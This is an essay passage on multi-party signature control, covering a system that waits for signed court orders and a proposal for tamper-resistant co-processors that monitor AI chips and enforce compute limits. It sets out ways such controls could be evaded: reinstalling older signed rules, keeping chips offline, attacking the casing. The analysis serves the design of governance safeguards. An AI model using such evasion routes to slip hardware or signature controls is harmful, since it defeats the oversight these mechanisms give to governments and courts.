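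If an order is reversed after the system has acted on it, the reversal alone does not specify what the system should do next. Suppose the panel ordered 4,000 addresses changed, the system changed them, and the appeals court then set the order aside. If some of those people have since moved, restoring the old addresses would overwrite correct addresses with outdated ones. The system should keep the old values, report what has changed, and wait for a signed order that specifies what to restore.

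### Chips whose rules several parties control

Several parties' signatures could also control the hardware that AI runs on. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for AI chips. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant casing. It would monitor the chip's work and could enforce rules such as a limit on the size of a training run. The rules could change only if enough of the designated parties signed the new version. Those parties might be governments that do not trust one another.

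Choosing the signing rule is as political here as in a commission. If two governments must both sign, neither can change the rules for the other's chips on its own, but either can block an urgent correction. If any three of five signatures are enough, three governments could impose rules that make the other two countries' chips useless. The parties might require all five signatures to tighten a limit on one country's chips and only three to repair a fault, but then somebody has to decide whether a given update tightens a limit or repairs a fault.

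Old rules still carry valid signatures, so a chip's owner could reinstall last year's looser version unless the processor refuses any version number lower than its current one. The owner could also keep the chip offline so that it never receives a stricter version. To prevent this, the parties could make each version expire and have the chip stop working without a new one. But any group large enough to block a new version could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign.

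A court's gate can run in a building the court controls, but these chips would sit in the data centres of the companies and governments they are meant to restrain. The owner would have years to attack the casing, and it is unclear whether any casing would withstand a well-equipped state laboratory. The keys that the chip uses to check signatures would also have to last as long as the chip, through changes of government and perhaps a switch to post-quantum signatures.

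Such a chip could limit how much computation an AI system uses, but it could not replace the gate in the benefits case. Deleting 4,000 records takes very little computation, and the chip could not check whether two judges had ordered the deletion.
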